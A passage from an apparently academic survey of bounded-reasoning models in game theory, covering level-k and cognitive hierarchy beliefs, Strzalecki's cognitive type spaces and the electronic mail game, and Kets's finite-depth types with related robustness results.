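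Two results hold for complete structures. First, the possible choices of k-types who are rational and have k − 1 orders of belief in rationality are exactly the level-k choices. Second, across types from all groups, the possible choices of those who are rational and have m − 1 orders of belief in rationality are exactly the m-rationalizable actions, whatever the anchor. These can include actions other than the choices of levels m and above.

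Their undercutting game illustrates the second result. Two players each choose a number from 1 to 10. A player wins 1 by choosing exactly one less than the other, and both win 1 if both choose 1. Otherwise a player gets nothing. Each round of elimination removes the highest remaining number. If the anchor is certain to choose 5, levels 1 to 4 choose 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and higher levels stay at 1, so nobody above level 0 chooses 8.

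A 3-type chooses 8 because she is certain that her opponent is a 2-type who will choose 9. The 2-type chooses 9 because he is certain that his opponent is a 1-type who will choose 10. He is also certain that this 1-type expects 5 but will not choose 4, the best reply. Since 8 and 9 are best replies to what the two players expect, the 3-type is rational and believes that the 2-type is rational. She does not believe that he believes she is rational, but 8 requires only two rounds.

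The anchor fixes what a 1-type believes, but only belief in rationality connects those beliefs to what a 1-type does. A player with m − 1 orders of belief in rationality can always be an (m + 1)-type, who would need one more order to make that connection. The first half of Theorem 1 relies on the same fact, since the anchor takes k rounds to reach type k. Liu and Ziegler therefore pair their results on consistent types with the two results of Brandenburger and colleagues.

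The two frameworks treat a strictly dominated anchor differently. With the anchor (D, r), a 1-type of player 1 in the unchanged game is certain that player 2 will choose r, which is irrational for him, so she cannot believe that he is rational. If the anchors for both players give some weight to strictly dominated actions, a k-type can have at most k − 1 orders of belief in rationality, so the level does limit reasoning about rationality. In the lifted game, a type-1 player can expect type 0 to choose r and still have common belief in rationality.

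Common belief in rationality is a weaker assumption in the lifted game, because a rational type 0 may do anything. Liu and Ziegler have to add their consistency test to find out whether a choice fits reasoning about the original payoffs, whereas Brandenburger and colleagues can address that question directly. However, the lifted game can represent a player who divides her belief between levels 0, 1 and 2. The groups in the unchanged game correspond to the level-k model, in which each player is certain that the others are exactly one level below her, and they would need different conditions to represent a cognitive hierarchy.

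In the lifted game, a level is a label that each player knows, and no player has two, whereas an epistemic type can belong to several groups at once. For example, a player 1 who expects r, and is certain that player 2 expects D, is both a 1-type and a 2-type under the anchor (D, r). Brandenburger and colleagues prove that some such overlap is unavoidable in a complete structure. They conclude that a type does not determine the number of orders of belief in rationality, because a type in two groups would need two numbers. They also warn that a theorist who is free to choose a different condition for each group could probably justify any solution concept.

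The warning does not apply to Liu and Ziegler in one respect, because they assume rationality and common belief in rationality for every type. But in KL and KC, the modeler still stipulates each type's beliefs. The lifted game shows what a level-3 player believes about her opponent's level, but it doesn't explain why she believes it.

### What an observed choice reveals

Brandenburger and colleagues also apply their results to experiments. In a small beauty contest, three players choose a number from 1 to 5, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Eliminating dominated choices removes 5, 4, 3 and 2 in successive rounds. With a uniform anchor, level 1 chooses 2 and every higher level chooses 1. A researcher who classifies people by level would therefore classify anyone who chooses 3 or 4 as level 0. Yet a rational player can choose 4, and one who also believes that the others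 are rational can choose 3. The researcher would classify a person who chooses 2 as level 1, although 2 survives three rounds and so is consistent with rationality and two orders of belief in rationality.

Choices in the 11–20 game reveal even less about reasoning. Elimination removes nothing, so every request is compatible with common belief in rationality, including a request for 19, which looks like the choice of a level-1 player with the anchor 20. Knowing the anchor would not help the researcher, because the second result holds for any anchor. The same choices remain possible even if everyone's beliefs start from the anchor the researcher has in mind.

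The three researchers have since revised their paper. They now emphasize that a level-k classification may overestimate how bounded people's reasoning is, according to the abstract in *From Anchors to Hierarchies* (2025), the University of Glasgow's announcement of a seminar by Friedenberg. The argument concerns the most reasoning that a choice allows. A person who asks for 19 may still have thought only one step ahead, but the request alone doesn't show whether they did.

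### Opponents of one's own level

KL and KC both require a player to think she is more sophisticated than her opponent. *Inclusive cognitive hierarchy* (Koriyama and Ozkes, 2021) changes the cognitive hierarchy model so that players do not rule out opponents at their own level. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (Levin and Zhang, 2022) proposes NLK, a model in which the opponent may be less sophisticated than the player or equally sophisticated. Levin and Zhang argue that psychological research supports this view of how people judge others.

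The running game makes it possible to see what such a belief does. Suppose that both players are of type 1, that the anchor is (D, r), and that each gives the opponent's type 1 a probability s and type 0 the rest. If s is 0, these are the level-1 players of the classic models. If s is 1, they have no reason to think about the anchor at all. Elimination with these beliefs gives the following choices:

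| Probability s of an opponent at the same level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/3** | D | c |
| **Between 1/3 and 1/2** | M | c |
| **Above 1/2** | U | l |

When s is below one half, player 2 expects D with probability above one half and chooses c. Player 1 then expects c with probability s and r otherwise. M gives her 2 + s and D gives her 3 − 2s, so she switches from D to M when s passes 1/3. When s is above one half, player 2 works out that player 1's type 1 will not choose D, and the anchor has too little weight to justify c. He chooses l, and she chooses U. A level-1 player who thinks most people are like her thus makes the Nash equilibrium choice with no increase in her level.

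She also has to reason further to get there. When s is above one half, K2 no longer holds and the two type-1 players' choices depend on each other, so the players need four rounds, as in the original game.

Camerer and colleagues wanted to avoid this circularity. It does no harm in the running game, where elimination still leads to a single answer, but it can in other games. Suppose the two friends want to meet at the café or the park, and level 0 always goes to the café. If each friend is of type 1 and thinks the other is more likely to be at level 0 than at level 1, both go to the café. If each gives the other's type 1 a probability of 0.8, the café is still reasonable for a friend who expects type 1 to go there. The park is also reasonable for a friend who expects type 1 to go there, since he then expects to meet the other with probability 0.8. The theorist has to accept two predictions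 or also assume that players at the same level predict each other correctly.

Some evidence suggests that the extra freedom is useful. Levin and Zhang applied NLK to data from five earlier papers covering static games, games with several moves, and auctions. In many cases, a simple version explained the data better than Nash equilibrium or level-k, with the same number of parameters or fewer. Koriyama and Ozkes tested their model in a laboratory experiment on collective decisions and concluded that models of hierarchical thinking cannot explain the data well unless players allow for opponents at their own level.

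A player may think that her opponent reasons further than she does. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2025) describes an experiment designed to detect behaviour that could come from such a belief. Neither KL nor KC allows this belief, but the lifted game can represent it if K2 is replaced with a restriction that lets a player assign positive probability to higher types. Every type can reason without limit, so she could work out what a higher type might do.

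## Solving a fully specified type space of reasoning levels

KL and KC give all players of one level the same beliefs about their opponent's level. Strzalecki's 2014 model drops this requirement, so two people who can reason equally far may expect opponents of quite different levels. Because the model is closed, a theorist can solve it type by type. Strzalecki built it to explain the email game, a puzzle in which standard theory predicts that two people will ignore any number of reassuring messages.

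### Cognitive types

A cognitive type consists of a bound, k, and a probability distribution over the opponent's cognitive types. The bound is the largest number of times the player can work out a best reply. A cognitive type space lists the types of each player i and has two functions, k_i, which gives each type its bound, and ν_i, which gives each type its belief. It must satisfy one condition, for every type c with a bound above 0:

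ν_i(c)[opponent types whose bound is below k_i(c)] = 1

This is the same as K2, except that the number now measures ability.

A player's belief is about the opponent's type, which includes his beliefs as well as his bound. For example, player 2 might have two level-2 types, one certain of facing level 1 and the other thinking levels 0 and 1 equally likely. A level-3 player 1 can then be sure that player 2 is at level 2 without knowing which of these types he is.

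Every step in such a chain of beliefs leads to a lower level, so the chain always ends at level 0. This lets Strzalecki build a universal cognitive type space from the bottom up. Level 0 has one type, and so does level 1, which is certain of facing level 0. A level-2 type divides probability between those two, so there is one for every probability from 0 to 1 that it could assign to level 0. A level-3 type is a distribution over all the types at levels 0, 1 and 2, and so on. He proves that every cognitive type space maps into this one without changing anyone's beliefs. In the universal type space of Mertens and Zamir, by contrast, the belief hierarchies never end.

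The universal space contains both of the players who might choose M in the running game with the anchor (D, r). One has bound 2 and the other has bound 10, and each is certain that her opponent is at level 1. They make the same choice, but only the player with bound 10 could come to believe that her opponent is at level 3, expect l and switch to U. Strzalecki points out that raising someone's bound without changing her beliefs leaves her behaviour the same, while changing her beliefs at a given bound may alter it.

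The model still uses a single bound to limit both how far a player can reason and which opponents she can imagine. Liu and Ziegler separate these limits. Their framework allows a player who thinks her opponent is at level 5 but stops after two rounds of reasoning, and no cognitive type describes such a player.

### Two familiar special cases

Most applied models assume that a player's level determines her beliefs, so each level needs only one type. The level-k model is the type space in which type k assigns probability 1 to type k − 1. In the cognitive hierarchy model's type space, type k's beliefs are a fixed distribution of levels, restricted to levels below k and rescaled to sum to 1.

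As k grows, beliefs converge in the cognitive hierarchy space but not in the level-k space. With Poisson levels averaging 1.5, a cognitive hierarchy player gives level 0 a probability of 0.40 if she is at level 2, 0.28 at level 3 and 0.24 at level 4, and this probability approaches about 0.22 at higher levels. A level-k player puts all the probability on the level just below her own, so her belief moves up one level each time k does.

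Strzalecki turns this difference into a condition called nondiverging beliefs. For a constant κ below 1, the condition requires every increasing sequence of levels, such as 1, 2, 3, … or 1, 10, 100, …, to contain at least one level whose players assign a probability of less than κ to opponents at or above the previous level in the sequence. Level-k beliefs fail for any κ because, in the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, players at every level are certain that their opponent is at the previous one. Cognitive hierarchy beliefs satisfy the condition for any κ above zero because players at high enough levels give hardly any weight to other high levels.

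The condition can also hold when beliefs do not converge as the level rises. For example, it holds for every κ above α if each player above level 1 puts an extra probability α on the level directly below her and spreads the remaining 1 − α as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

### Cognitive equilibrium

A strategy specifies an action for every type a player might be. In a cognitive equilibrium, every type with a bound above 0 chooses a best reply to the opponent's strategy, given its belief about the opponent's type. Level 0 may choose any action. This is a Bayesian equilibrium in which level 0 has a constant payoff, as in the lifted game.

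To find a cognitive equilibrium, the theorist chooses an action for level 0, works out what level 1 does, then level 2, and so on. Each type has beliefs only about types already solved, so the circularity of ordinary equilibrium never arises. In the earlier type space with levels 0, 1 and 2 and the anchor (D, r), player 1's level-2 type is indifferent between M and D, and every other type above level 0 has a single best reply. There are therefore two cognitive equilibria, one where her level-2 type plays M and one where it plays D.

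If the type space also had a level 3, players at that level would know which of the two tied actions level 2 had picked. Players in a cognitive equilibrium are right about what each type does, though they may be wrong about which types they will meet. Strzalecki concedes that "equilibrium" is perhaps not the best name for this. The elimination procedure in the lifted game makes a weaker assumption, since it lets a player expect either action.

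He also defines a version without this knowledge, cognitive rationalizability. Level 0 may take any action, and each higher type keeps every action that is a best reply to some belief about what the lower types might do. With level-k beliefs, type k keeps exactly the actions that survive k rounds of elimination in the original game. With cognitive hierarchy beliefs, elimination can stop early. In the running game with an average level of 1.5, every higher type puts more than half of its weight on levels 0 and 1, both of which may choose D. Player 2 can therefore justify c at any level, and player 1 can justify M. Player 1's types from level 2 upwards keep U and M, and player 2's types from level 1 upwards keep l and c, whereas ordinary elimination leaves only U and l.

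### The email game

The email game comes from Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). In Strzalecki's version, two generals in different places face an enemy who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each decides separately whether to attack. A general who holds back always gets 0. A general who attacks a strong enemy gets −2 whatever the other does. If the enemy is weak, each gets 1 when both attack, but a general who attacks alone gets −2.

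Only player 1 learns whether the enemy is strong or weak. If he is weak, her computer automatically sends an email to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with a small probability ε, and the exchange stops when one does. The generals then see how many messages their own computers have sent. The possible results, with her count first, are

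(0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), …

The enemy is strong in (0, 0) and weak in all the others.

Suppose player 1's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and player 2's reply got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. Given that she received no reply, the probability that her message got lost is therefore ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε], or 1/(2 − ε). If ε is 0.1, this is about 0.53. The same calculation applies to both players at every later message count, so each player always thinks the last message from their computer is slightly more likely to have got lost than to have arrived.

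Now consider what rational generals do, with ε at 0.1:

- If player 1 has sent nothing, she knows that the enemy is strong and holds back.
- If player 2 has sent nothing, he thinks the enemy is strong with probability 1/(1 + ε), about 0.91. Even if he could count on player 1 to attack a weak enemy, attacking would give him −1.73 on average, so he holds back.
- If player 1 has sent one message, she knows that the enemy is weak, but with probability 0.53 player 2 has sent nothing and will hold back. Attacking gives her at most −0.58, so she holds back.
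- If player 2 has sent one message, he thinks with probability 0.53 that player 1 has sent only one and will hold back. The calculation is the same, and so is his decision.

The same argument applies to every message count, so holding back is the only behaviour that survives elimination, even after a million messages. By then the generals know that the enemy is weak, know that they both know it, and so on through a very large number of levels. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, however, attacking together would be an equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this difference as a sharp discontinuity at common knowledge. The example of type 50 in an earlier section has the same structure.

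Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave like this. He thought the discrepancy arose because game theorists use mathematical induction, while "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning". Strzalecki's version makes coordination a little harder than the original. Attacking a strong enemy together was an equilibrium in the original game, though a poor one, but in Strzalecki's version nobody who knows that the enemy is strong would attack.

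Some theorists have responded to the puzzle by redefining the distance between beliefs so that a million messages no longer count as close to common knowledge. Strzalecki instead keeps the intuitive idea of closeness and changes the assumptions about how people reason.

### When do the generals attack?

He first assumes that level-0 players always attack. A level-1 player 1 holds back if she has sent no messages and otherwise attacks, because she expects player 2 to attack. A level-1 player 2 attacks if he has sent a message and otherwise holds back, because the enemy is probably strong.

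At higher levels, the decision often depends on whether the opponent is a step behind. Suppose a general knows that the enemy is weak. She expects her opponent to attack if he has the higher of the two counts she thinks possible, and to hold back with probability q if he has the lower one. The chance that he holds back is then q/(2 − ε), and each percentage point of it costs her three hundredths, because she gets −2 and not 1. Her expected payoff from attacking is

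1 − 3q/(2 − ε)

so she attacks if q is at most (2 − ε)/3. When ε is 0.1, this threshold is 0.633.

Now suppose that the generals have cognitive hierarchy beliefs, with levels that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, and that player 1 has sent one message. If player 2 has sent none, his level 0 attacks and his level 1 holds back. At level 2, player 1 gives level 1 a probability of 0.6, just below the threshold, so she attacks, with an expected payoff of about 0.05. At level 3, she also considers a level-2 opponent, who would hold back too. This raises the probability q to 0.72, so she holds back, and all higher levels do the same for the same reason.

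If player 2 has sent one message, the only risk to him is that player 1 is at level 3 or above, since those levels do not attack after sending one message. They make up 19 per cent of the population, and no level of player 2 gives them a higher probability than that, so he attacks at every level. Player 1 can work this out, so after sending two messages she is certain that he will attack, and she attacks too. Every level of player 1 therefore attacks once she has sent at least two messages, and every level of player 2 attacks once he has sent at least one.

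Level-k beliefs lead to a different result. A player who is certain that her opponent is exactly one level lower has q equal to 1 whenever that opponent would hold back at the lower count. The table gives the smallest number of messages a general must have sent before attacking, with her number first:

| Level | Cognitive hierarchy, average level 1.5 | Level-k |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
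| **2** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **3** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **4** | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **5** | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **6** | 2, 1 | 4, 3 |

In the level-k column, the number grows without bound, and behaviour approaches the standard prediction that nobody ever attacks as k rises. In the cognitive hierarchy column, the number stops at two for her and one for him.

### Three theorems

Strzalecki's Theorem 2 covers all cognitive type spaces in which level 0 always attacks. Whatever the other levels believe, player 1 of level k attacks if her message count exceeds k/2, and player 2 if his exceeds (k − 1)/2. Level-k beliefs are the worst case, because they put as much weight as possible on the opponent who might hold back. If the generals have level-k beliefs but the population follows the same Poisson distribution, 56 per cent of people in player 1's position attack after sending one message, 93 per cent after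 two and more than 99 per cent after three. For any fixed distribution of types, the share who attack approaches 100 per cent as the number of messages grows.

Theorem 3 shows that a single number of messages is enough for every type, however high its bound, if beliefs are nondiverging with κ equal to (2 − ε)/3, the threshold for q. If no number were enough, then for every count n some types of player 2 would hold back. K(n) denotes the lowest level among them. A type that knows the enemy is weak holds back only if it fears that an opponent at a lower level will do so, so K(n) must rise with n. Player 2's type at level K(n) holds back at count n only if he assigns probability at least (2 − ε)/3 to types of player 1 that hold back at the same count, all of which have levels above K(n − 1). But nondiverging beliefs rule out that much weight on such high levels for at least one n, which is a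 contradiction.

The condition is fairly weak. With ε at 0.1, the generals can put an extra 60 per cent weight on the level directly below their own, and there is still a number of messages at which everyone attacks. The result fails when people are nearly certain that their opponent is just below their own level. Limited reasoning alone is therefore not enough for Theorem 3, which fails for level-k players even though their reasoning is just as limited as that of cognitive hierarchy players. The theorem depends on people at high levels expecting to meet mostly people at much lower levels, who in turn expect the same.

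Theorem 4 covers a population in which a share δ of people have no limit on their reasoning and know this share. If δ is below one third, everyone still attacks after a sufficiently large number of messages. The bounded types behave as before because they never consider meeting an unbounded one. An unbounded general who has seen enough messages knows that all the bounded opponents will attack. Even if the other unbounded people all hold back, her expected payoff from attacking is 1 − 3δ, which is positive when δ is below one third. Attacking is therefore worthwhile whatever the other unbounded people do, so the prediction is not ambiguous here, although opponents at one's own level made it ambiguous when the two friends tried to meet.

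The theorem relaxes the rule that players believe their opponents reason at a lower level than they do, but only for this type. A bounded player still cannot believe that her opponent reasons at a higher level than she does, which is the kind of belief that Halevy and colleagues designed their experiment to detect.

### An experiment with repeated rounds

In *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), Colin Camerer describes an experiment in which people played a version of the email game several times, with a new partner each time. As Strzalecki reports it, people attacked more often when they had exchanged more messages. In the early rounds very few held back, and nobody did after six or more messages. Standard theory predicts that everyone would hold back.

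Strzalecki regards these early rounds as exactly what Theorem 3 predicts. They fit the theorem, but they do not show that people had cognitive hierarchy beliefs. Even with level-k beliefs and the payoffs above, only someone at level 12 or higher would hold back after sending six messages, and estimates from other games find hardly anyone at such levels. The early rounds are evidence against unlimited reasoning, but they do little to show which model of limited reasoning is right.

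In later rounds, people wanted more and more messages before they would attack. Eventually they wanted more than the experimenters allowed, and coordination broke down. Strzalecki suggests that people may have learned that others were more sophisticated than they had thought, or that they may have had more time to analyze the game and moved to higher levels themselves.

The table above helps to compare them. If beliefs come from a fixed cognitive hierarchy, players never need more than two messages, however high their level. Beliefs about the population would also have to change a lot, since raising the average level from 1.5 to 3 only increases player 2's number from one to two. Level-k players need more messages at every second level, so a steady rise in their own levels would be enough. The later rounds therefore suggest either that people substantially revised their beliefs about others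 or that they saw their opponents as only slightly less sophisticated than themselves. The cap on messages complicates this inference because it makes the game formally different from the one in the theorems.

### What level 0 does to the result

These results assume that level 0 attacks. If level 0 never attacks, neither does anyone else, whatever their level and however many messages are sent. Strzalecki does not find this troubling, because holding back together is also an equilibrium when everyone knows that the enemy is weak. The puzzle was that the better equilibrium, attacking together, disappeared, and his model restores it. That is a fair answer, but forecasting behaviour still requires knowing which kind of level 0 people have in mind.

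With the usual uniform anchor, level 0 attacks half the time, so level 1 expects −0.5 from attacking a weak enemy and holds back, as does every higher level. With this anchor and these payoffs, the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models make the same prediction as unlimited reasoning, and would do so even if the enemy's weakness were common knowledge. Level 1 attacks only if level 0 attacks with a probability above two thirds, and Strzalecki states that any such probability is enough for Theorems 2 and 3.

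He also shows that the results can hold with a level 0 who tosses a coin if the payoffs are different. A joint attack on a weak enemy is now worth M and a failed attack −L. The results hold, and standard theory still predicts that nobody attacks, if (1 − ε)M < L < M. With ε at 0.1, the loss from attacking alone must be between 90 and 100 per cent of the gain from attacking together, so this works only for a narrow range of games.

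A more natural level 0 holds back until his computer has sent m messages, then attacks. The conclusions of Theorems 2 and 3 are the same for any m, however large. This level 0 never attacks a strong enemy, so he can even be rational.

People who design auctions and other rules for strategic situations have worried that their rules might fail if participants' beliefs about beliefs about beliefs differ slightly from what the designers assumed. Strzalecki concludes that designers can worry less about this when participants are limited reasoners, but have to worry about how the lowest types behave instead. This seems a good trade only when there is some evidence about how naive people approach a new game.

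### Other coordination experiments

Kneeland (2016) finds support for limited reasoning in a wider class of coordinated-attack games, in which players receive public or private information about how hard it is to succeed. In experiments, people attack when their information is good enough, and they respond differently to public and private information. Kneeland shows that models with limited depth of reasoning robustly predict these patterns, while equilibrium gets the roles of the two kinds of information wrong.

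Other results fit less well. Strzalecki acknowledges in a footnote that people behaved differently from Camerer's subjects in similar coordination games studied by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) and by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), but does not explain the differences.

Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, tested several versions of the email game in the laboratory. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson had predicted that people would take more notice of the messages if they chose whether to send them, or if sending them had a cost. The experiments gave this little support and in some cases contradicted it. This suggests that people's responses to messages depend on details of the game that a distribution of levels leaves out, though the experiments don't directly test cognitive equilibrium, which concerns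 automatic messages.

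## Modelling players who cannot reason past a finite order

Strzalecki's bound limits how many best replies a general can work out, but not what she can believe. Once she has sent two emails, her message count determines how likely she thinks it is that player 2 knows the enemy is weak, that he knows she knows it, and so on at every order. Someone who could reason only to a finite order would have no opinion on most of these questions, and Harsanyi's types cannot represent such a person.

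### Why ordinary types have no limit

In an ordinary type space, as in Harsanyi's price war, the probabilities that types assign to each other determine every type's beliefs at every order. This is true even in a small type space. If each player has a single type and both are certain that the economy is strong, each is also certain that the other is certain, and so on at every order. Labelling a type "depth 2" does not remove the higher-order beliefs that the label is meant to rule out.

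The lifted game acquires this feature once a theorist adds a type space. That is why level 0 needed a belief b, although nobody knew what b should be.

Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, solves the problem by limiting the events to which a type can assign a probability. Each type has its own σ-algebra (the collection of events its probability distribution covers), which may group several of the opponent's types together. The type then assigns a probability to the group but not to its individual members.

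### A coarse view of the opponent

In one of Kets's examples, a state of the world is either high or low, and Ann and Bob have four types each. The table applies to both players:

| Type | Certain that the state is | Certain that the opponent's type is |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | high | 1 or 2 |
| **2** | high | 3 or 4 |
| **3** | low | 1 or 2 |
| **4** | low | 3 or 4 |

Ann's type 1 believes that the state is high. She also believes that Bob thinks so, because his types 1 and 2 both do. But she has no belief about whether Bob believes that she thinks the state is high. His type 1 believes this, while his type 2 believes that she thinks it is low, and she assigns a probability only to the two types together. Even fifty-fifty odds would be a definite third-order belief. In an ordinary type space, she would have to divide the probability between the two types.

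Kets says that a type has depth k if it can assign a probability to every event described by the state and the opponent's beliefs up to order k − 1, but not to events that depend on the opponent's beliefs at order k. A type of depth 1 has beliefs only about the state. All the types in the table have depth 2. Types of different depths can appear in the same type space, so a player may be unsure how deeply her opponent thinks.

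A theorist cannot choose the groups freely. Suppose Ann's σ-algebra put Bob's types 1 and 3 in one group and types 2 and 4 in another. She could then say what Bob believes about her view of the state but not what he believes about the state itself, so her depth would be unclear. Kets rules out such groupings by requiring a type of finite depth to distinguish two opponent types exactly when their beliefs differ at or below some order.

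### When a player cannot calculate her payoff

Kets assumes that players reach an equilibrium, which makes it possible to study the effect of limited depth separately from the effect of wrong guesses about behaviour. The assumption may seem odd for people who can reason only to a finite depth, but it suits situations in which they have experience. Players who have settled into an equilibrium have no uncertainty left if everyone knows the payoffs, but they may still be unsure about each other's beliefs if the payoffs are private.

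Equilibrium now also requires that each type be able to calculate the expected payoff of each of her actions, given the opponent's strategy. Kets calls a strategy that allows this comprehensible. In some games the condition makes no difference. For example, if one action is best in the high state and another in the low state, whatever the opponent does, the types in the table make the same choices as ordinary types with the same first- and second-order beliefs.

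It does matter in another of Kets's games, which has four states and three actions, A, B and C. In state 1, A always pays 1, and in state 2, B always pays 1. In state 3, A and B pay 1 if the opponent chooses the same action, and in state 4 they pay 1 if one player chooses A and the other B. C pays 1 in every state if both players choose it. Everything else pays nothing. Each player has eight types of depth 2, and each type assigns probabilities to the pairs of opponent types 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, but not to the individual types within a pair.

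Suppose that types 1 to 4 choose the action that is safe in the state they expect:

| Type | Expected state | Expected opponent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | 1 | 1 or 2 for type 1; 3 or 4 for type 2 | A |
| **3 and 4** | 2 | 1 or 2 for type 3; 3 or 4 for type 4 | B |
| **5** | 3 | 1 or 2 | A |
| **6** | 3 | 3 or 4 | B |
| **7** | 4 | 5 or 6 | cannot calculate |

Type 7 wants to choose the opposite of her opponent's action. Type 5 chooses A and type 6 chooses B, but she assigns no separate probabilities to the two types, so neither A nor B has an expected payoff for her. The proposed strategies are therefore not an equilibrium. In an ordinary type space with the same first- and second-order beliefs, type 7 could be certain that she faces type 5. She would then choose B, and the strategies could be completed to form an equilibrium. Everyone choosing C is an equilibrium in both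 cases.

Kets proves that this problem is general. An ordinary type space preserves all the equilibria of a depth-k space, in every game, exactly when it generates the same beliefs up to order k and the players commonly believe this. But for every depth-k space in which beliefs at order k can matter, and every ordinary space that extends it, some game has an equilibrium in the ordinary space that the limited players could not follow. No ordinary type space therefore reproduces their equilibrium behaviour in all games. The same holds for rationalizability, so the result does not depend on players having correct conjectures.

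An ordinary type space in which beliefs up to order k determine all the higher ones does not model a player with finite depth of reasoning. A strategy in such a space cannot depend on anything beyond order k, but if Ann can reason about Bob's beliefs up to order k, she can also reason about all his higher beliefs, because they follow from the lower ones.

A researcher who needs only the predictions can more simply keep an ordinary type space and discard every equilibrium in which a player's action depends on beliefs of too high an order. Kets calls the remaining ones finite-order equilibria and shows that they match the equilibria of the limited players. The finite-depth types are still useful for explaining which equilibria to discard.

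If action C were removed from the example, the ordinary players would still have an equilibrium but the limited players would not. Kets does not regard this as a defect, because some strategies are too complicated for people with limited capacity to reason about. In such games, a non-equilibrium model such as level-k may describe these people better.

### A little doubt about the opponent's depth

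Ordinary types all have infinite depth, and they also believe that everyone else does, believe that everyone else believes it, and so on. In *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, Heifetz and Kets (2018) prove that ordinary types are exactly the types that meet these conditions. They then ask what happens if common belief in infinite depth is only almost true.

The question arose from global games. Suppose that two people decide whether to invest in a project whose quality is θ. Each gets θ if both invest. Someone who invests alone gets θ − 1, and someone who does not invest gets 0. If both know that θ is between 0 and 1, each does best to invest if the other invests and to stay out otherwise, so both actions are rationalizable. In an example from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993), each person instead sees θ with a small private error. Somebody whose signal is below 0 does not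 invest. Somebody whose signal is just above 0 has to worry that the other's signal is below 0, so she stays out too, and the same reasoning then applies to slightly higher signals. A similar argument runs downwards from 1, where investing pays even alone. The two arguments meet at one half, so the only rationalizable choice is to invest above one half and stay out below it, however small the errors are.

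Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that, when the possible payoffs are varied enough, each rationalizable action of an ordinary type is the only rationalizable action for some other type with almost the same beliefs up to a very high order. A researcher who can measure beliefs only up to some finite order can therefore never safely rule out any of a type's rationalizable actions.

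Heifetz and Kets show that the result depends on common belief in infinite depth. In their version of the investment game, θ is either 2 or −1, and a player assigns probability p to θ = 2. Her expected payoff from investing is 3p − 1 if the other player invests and 3p − 2 if he does not, so both actions are reasonable when p is between 1/3 and 2/3.

A player of depth 1 has beliefs about θ but none about her opponent's beliefs, and acts as if he might do anything. If her p is one half, she can justify either action, and so can every depth-1 player whose p is close to one half. A depth-2 player with a similar p who believes she faces such an opponent can also justify either action, because he might choose either. The same reasoning applies to players of greater depth, and finally to players of infinite depth who believe that others have infinite depth, believe that others believe it, and so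 on for m steps, but no further. For every m, some of these players have two rationalizable actions, and so do all players with sufficiently similar beliefs.

Heifetz and Kets also describe a class of models in which every strict equilibrium is robust in this sense. In a strict equilibrium, each player would do worse by switching to any other action. Since robustness alone does not favour any of the strict equilibria in these models, a theorist who wants a sharp prediction needs a further criterion, such as choosing the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. She can use one without worrying that a tiny change in beliefs will overturn the prediction.

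Heifetz went further in *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* (2019). The paper shows that several actions remain robustly rationalizable in Carlsson and van Damme's games even if finite depth of reasoning is only an "extremely remote rumor", meaning that someone suspects that someone suspects, and so on, that somebody might have a finite depth.

These results depend on the depth-1 player having no idea what her opponent will do. If she instead had the uniform anchor of the level-k model, she would expect him to invest half the time. Her expected payoff from investing would then be 3p − 1.5, so she would invest if p was above one half and stay out if it was below. A depth-2 player with p at 0.6 who expected to face a depth-1 player with the same p would also invest, and so would everyone above her in such a chain. Both actions would remain only if p was exactly one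 half. So doubt about depth restores several equilibria only when it comes with uncertainty about what naive people do, which an anchor removes.

Doubts about rationality have a similar effect. Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, replace common belief in rationality with a sequence λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, …, where λₙ is the probability that players attach to belief in rationality at order n − 1. Under common belief, every λₙ is 1. They find that Weinstein and Yildiz's result still holds if λₙ stays above a certain threshold at every order, but fails if λₙ falls towards zero. In the email game, a general who has seen a million messages holds back because of a very long chain of reasoning, and she needs confidence in every step. If her confidence fades, the early steps no longer determine what she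 does. A hard cap on n looks like the extreme case, with complete confidence up to the cap and none beyond it.

### Merged types, step types and lists of facts

Cianciaruso and Germano (2011), in *Quotient Spaces of Boundedly Rational Types*, limit how well a player can tell her own types apart. They start with ordinary types and merge those whose beliefs agree up to some order ℓ. A player of level ℓ has to choose the same action for all the types in a merged group, and she weighs her payoff over the whole group.

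In the email game, a player 1 of level 2 can distinguish between having sent no messages, one message, and two or more. Suppose that player 2 has no limit, that the payoffs are those of the generals in the previous section, and that ε is 0.1. For the usual reasons, both generals hold back after one message or none, and a fully rational player 1 would also hold back after exactly two. The level-2 player 1 knows only that she has sent at least two, which leaves a 0.1 chance that player 2 has sent only one. If he attacks after two messages or more, her expected payoff from attacking is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.7. She therefore attacks, and so does he, which means that her inability to count past two makes coordination possible.

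Cianciaruso and Germano prove that, for any number of messages, some pair of levels has an equilibrium in which the generals attack once they have sent that many, provided messages rarely get lost. They point out that this fits Camerer's finding that people attack after a few messages. It would have fitted almost any other finding too, since the levels are free to vary. When players are unsure of each other's levels, Cianciaruso and Germano assume a common prior over those levels, so this version of the model cannot include the overconfidence of level-k players, who all think their opponents are less sophisticated.

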